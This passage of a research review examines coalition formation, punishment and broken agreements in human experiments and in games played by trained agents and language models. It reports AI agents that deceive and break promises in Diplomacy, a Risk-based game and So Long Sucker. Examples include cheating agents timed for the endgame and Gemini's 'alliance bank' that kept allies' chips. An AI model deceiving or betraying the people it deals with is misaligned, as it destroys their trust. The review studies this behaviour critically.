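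The equal three-way split was much more durable, with an 86% chance of lasting another second. Any two of the three players could have raised their points from 4 to 6 by breaking away. They may have held back because they feared what would follow or because they liked equal shares, and the experiment can't distinguish these motives. The theory of endless games doesn't strictly apply here either, because everyone knew that the game would stop at 360 points. In the last second the core is empty, so no plan for this game is a perfect coalitional equilibrium.

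Most choices followed immediate gain. In the last ten games, 87% of offers and 78% of acceptances gave the person who made them at least as much per second as before. But people also rewarded loyalty. After accounting for some people being generally less willing to accept offers, each tempting offer that a partner had let pass made a player about 6 percentage points less likely to accept one. Tremewan and Vanberg report that this effect almost vanished in the last ten games, and conclude that experienced players stop rewarding loyalty. However, the notes to their regression table define the period as the last ten seconds. If the notes are right, loyalty faded as the end of each game approached, as one would expect if players were loyal for the sake of future rewards.

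Tremewan and Vanberg also estimated whether a player could gain in the long run by accepting less now. They found only one such case, in which taking 10 points was slightly better than taking 11. Their estimate assumes that the next division depends only on the current one, so it can't detect punishment that follows a deserter from one coalition to the next. All the switching did not even out the players' total points. Only 45% of games ended with each player holding at least a quarter of the points, and in 15% someone ended with less than a twelfth.

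The pattern was similar in an earlier experiment by Marco Battaglini and Thomas Palfrey (2012), which Tremewan and Vanberg describe. In that experiment, an agreed division stayed in force until a majority replaced it. Most committees rotated through pairs who split the money about equally, and the equal three-way split was again by far the most stable. The committees did not follow an equilibrium that theorists had found, in which the proposer takes everything.

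### Voting out a greedy agent

In *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*, Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012) had people form coalitions by delegation. In each round of a three-person game, a player could hand her power to another player, the agent, who then divided whatever the coalition earned. The players had unequal strength because some coalitions earned more than others. They played a fixed number of rounds and could choose a different agent in each one.

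An agent who kept a large share gained in that round but risked losing the position. Within a round, the strong player often divided the money roughly in line with the Shapley value or the nucleolus, two standard measures from coalition theory. The Shapley value pays each player her average contribution over all the orders in which the group could assemble. The nucleolus makes the most dissatisfied coalition as satisfied as possible. Over all rounds the differences mostly evened out, and equal division best described about 80% of the groups. Nash and colleagues attribute this partly to the voting, because the other players tended to vote out selfish agents and treat them selfishly in return.

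People can therefore punish one member of a group without a contract or a court. But the person they punished had abused a position, not joined a breakaway pair.

### Trained agents that sign agreements and break them

The first programs that learned such games by trial and error did not learn to form alliances on their own. Edward Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied games in which one player's gain is always somebody else's loss. Two players can gain by working together against a third, but each would rather let the other do the work. Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed to cooperate until they could offer each other contracts that the game enforced. In the basic version, a contract covered a single step, so agents could change partners at every step but could not break an agreement within one.

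*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (János Kramár and colleagues, 2022) examines AI agents that can break agreements. In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War. All units are equally strong, so an attack usually needs support from a second unit, often an ally's. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and no rule makes them keep their promises.

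Kramár and colleagues let pairs of agents agree on restrictions on their next moves. Each agent simulated how the game might go with and without the agreement. Agents that negotiated did better than agents that couldn't. But agents did better still if they made an agreement and then chose their best move assuming their partner would comply.

The researchers then tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had cheated them. Others also spent the rest of the game trying to damage the cheat's position, which reduced the gains from cheating much more than refusing to negotiate did. When the researchers let cheats learn when to break agreements with these retaliating agents, the cheats kept more than 99.7% of their agreements. They broke the few others late in the game, when the victim could do little to retaliate, and gained a slight advantage.

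This is the best experimental evidence that future punishment can protect short-lived agreements. It also shows that this protection fails near the end, as the theory predicts. But the researchers built the readiness to punish into the agents. In a perfect coalitional equilibrium, players must want to carry out a punishment even when it hurts them, and this experiment doesn't test whether they would.

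Some alliances in Diplomacy form without negotiation. Meta AI's Diplodocus, also from 2022, plays Gunboat, a version in which players can't send messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert player named Zijlstra describes games in which Diplodocus used tactically pointless moves to signal cooperation. Guelev's point that moves alone don't reveal an alliance helps explain why this could work. Players have reason to make useful moves whether or not they want an ally, so a move with no tactical use is better evidence of some other intention. This account relies on Zijlstra's interpretation of a few memorable games.

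### Language models that must win alone

More recent experiments use general-purpose language models, which negotiate in ordinary English. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a game for them in *Cooperate to Compete*, based on the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret pair of regions to conquer, and the first to succeed wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation, send troops to help another player, and attack. Promises are not binding, so alliances can change throughout the game.

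To find out what negotiation contributes, the researchers gave agents different instructions or restrictions from the same 162 starting positions.

| Condition | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No special instruction | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Deal with one opponent only | 16.7% |
| Negotiate more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Seek more support from opponents | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

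Agents restricted to one partner won 27 of 162 games, compared with 36 of 162 for unrestricted agents. That would fit with changing allies being valuable, but chance could well produce a gap of that size. The restriction also reduced the number of players an agent could talk to, so even a reliable difference would not show how much switching itself helped. The drop to 20 wins without negotiation is harder to attribute to chance.

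The instruction that mentioned deception raised the win rate, but hardly more than the two that didn't. Deception also differs from breaking a promise, since a player can mislead an ally about her aims and still do everything she promised. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations, judging by its private reasoning, yet it kept 77.7% of its agreements. The average agent deceived in 20.2% of its negotiations and kept 70.2% of its agreements.

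O'Neill and colleagues also recruited 40 people, who played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. People won 41.5% of the games, compared with 22.0% for the average agent from the same positions and 44.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept 65.4% of their agreements. The paper's summary describes them as significantly less reliable than the models, but the difference is statistically clear only against Gemini. People also bargained harder and almost never promised troops. People and Gemini both spoke to more opponents than the average agent did, and were more willing to attack those they had negotiated with.

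In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play France in the game Diplomacy and tracked the promises that four of them made over eight games each. One language-model judge picked out the promises, and a second compared them with France's next orders. Average breach rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The models kept promises to stay neutral most often, breaking 10% to 30% of them. They broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units.

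Duffy and colleagues interpret this as strategic, since the models mostly kept the promises that required the least sacrifice. Incompetence may be part of the explanation. The judges counted a failure to act as a breach, and the models often got support orders wrong. A model that tried to help but wrote an invalid order would therefore appear to have broken its promise deliberately.

Another of their comparisons suggests that promises do restrain some models. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the study's scoring scale. With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory.

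Players who make temporary pacts also have to know when the pacts expire. The formal models set this in advance, but a transcript in *Agent Island* (2026), a game in which language models vote against each other, shows a player trying to work it out. In the third round, the player treated a pact from the first round as binding but was unsure whether an understanding from the second still applied. It then looked for the vote that would do most to break up the bloc threatening its main ally.

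### So Long Sucker

John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and two colleagues devised the four-player game *So Long Sucker* in 1950. Players capture each other's chips, and a player who runs out is eliminated unless somebody gives her one. Only one player can win. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (2024) proposes the game as a test for trained agents because it combines temporary alliances with inevitable betrayal.

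In January 2026, an independent project ran 146 games among four language models. Its report, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, emphasises a trick by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini offered to hold its allies' chips "for safekeeping" in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, then declared the bank closed. The report links such manipulation to Gemini's 70% win rate in the longest games.

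But the breakdown in *Deception Scales*, from the same project, shows that Gemini won 90% of the long games in which players could talk and 70% of those in which they couldn't. The project's totals imply ten games of each kind, so the difference is two wins. The bank illustrates what can go wrong when one partner gives something up now and the other is supposed to return the favor later, but these numbers don't show that the bank helped Gemini win.

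When four copies of Gemini played each other 16 times, the alliance bank disappeared and the players talked constantly about "rotation", meaning a fair order of turns. Each won about a quarter of the games. The project concludes that Gemini cooperates with players it expects to reciprocate. The change in how it talked fits that conclusion, but the equal win rates aren't evidence for it, since four identical players would win about equally often even if they all cheated.

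In a second phase, 605 people each finished a game against three models, and people won 88.4% of the games. The models mostly targeted each other instead of joining forces against the human, their strongest opponent. When a model captured a pile, it targeted another model 86% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if it chose at random among its three opponents.

The human win rate may be too high, because only about one session in ten led to a finished game. The project argues that people weren't quitting to avoid defeat, since few of those who left had already been eliminated. But 98% of the abandoned games stopped before anyone was eliminated, so this doesn't show whether the people who left were losing.

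### Networks of agents that settle once

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) come closest to the language of coalition theory in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*. They used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from early 2024. The agents sorted themselves into teams to answer a question that needed mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. In each round, every agent considered whether to stay or move, and one agent could change teams. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. They ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods.

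In Guo and colleagues' method, Coalition-of-Thought, an agent lists each team's abilities, looks for gaps and overlaps, estimates how well the team would do, considers how much effort coordination would take, and then states a preference. The outcome is Nash-stable if no single agent would rather be in another team or alone.

| Method | Stable outcomes | Consistency of repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
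| Random teams | 28.3% | |
| Asking directly | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Joining the team with the highest immediate share | 52.1% | 0.71 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 |

Agents in the study change teams only on the way to a single settlement, and they earn nothing along the way. Every episode starts afresh, so nobody can reward or punish past behaviour. Despite its title, the study therefore doesn't test changing coalitions in the repeated-game sense. Its stability test also covers only one agent moving at a time, so a joint move by Bella and Carol would not count.

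It is not even clear that the stable outcomes are stable by the study's own payoffs. A team's value is the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination cost of $0.15\,|S|^{1.3}$ for a team $S$, and the members split it equally. The stronger GPT-4 agent has scores of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76, so alone it gets

$$\frac{0.68+0.73+0.76}{3}-0.15\approx 0.57.$$

With the best available partner, it would get only 0.19. The other five agents also do best alone, so by this formula the only stable outcome is six teams of one. The agents still formed larger teams that Guo and colleagues counted as stable, because the researchers checked stability by asking the models what they preferred. The 73.2% therefore measures whether the models' stated preferences become stable. Guo and colleagues stress that consistency matters more than rationality in their results, and the table supports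 this.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) did repeat the payoffs in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. Three language models decided ten times whether to pay into a common fund, the same kind of dilemma as the neighbours' well. The models tended to stop cooperating towards the end. But they couldn't talk to each other, so no pair could agree to contribute together, and the experiment can't show whether a plan that stops individuals from deviating also stops groups.

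### Does punishing one partner split a pair?

According to the scapegoat argument, a plan can stop two players from breaking away together by threatening to punish only one of them. No experiment described here tests this. Kramár and colleagues' agents punished partners who had broken an agreement by acting alone, and the groups in Nash and colleagues' study voted out individual agents. A direct test needs a pair of players who can gain by leaving together and a punishment that falls on only one of them.

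Tremewan and Vanberg's recordings include thousands of decisions about whether to join a new pair. They could be used to check whether people later shut out a particular member of that pair, but the published analysis doesn't cover this. The rapid turnover of pairs suggests that any such punishment was weak, as expected when play lasts 30 seconds and players can't announce threats.

The prediction about side payments is also untested. Ali and Liu find that a breakaway pair is harder to split when its members can pay each other secretly. *Cooperate to Compete* has something like secret payments, because players can't see troops passing between two others. They see only the actions that they take or that target them. O'Neill and colleagues did not compare this with a version in which everyone sees the transfers.

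### Do allies part when the job is done?

Guelev's enemies turn on each other once they have eliminated the third. Some games with language models are similar. In one from *Cooperate to Compete*, Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, renewed the alliance to get Blue's troops, then betrayed Blue on turn 17 and won. In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games, models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, who are natural allies early on and rivals later. When their own territory grew, almost all the models rated the other powers as more hostile.

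*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) finds that in online Diplomacy games between people, a friendship two seasons old has a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for one that has lasted ten seasons or more. Hostility lasts much longer, with only 7% of two-season conflicts and 5% of those over ten seasons ending in reconciliation.

If alliances ended because they had achieved a shared aim, the risk of a breakup should jump when the common enemy falls. These figures group friendships by age, so they can't show such a jump. They also don't show that time builds trust, because pairs with conflicting interests may break up early and leave the more compatible pairs behind. The language-model games *Cooperate to Compete* and *So Long Sucker* have a different limitation, which is that only one player can win. Allies therefore have to turn on each other eventually, whether or not the alliance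 has achieved its purpose. Guelev's two survivors could still agree to a truce, but players in these two games don't have that option.
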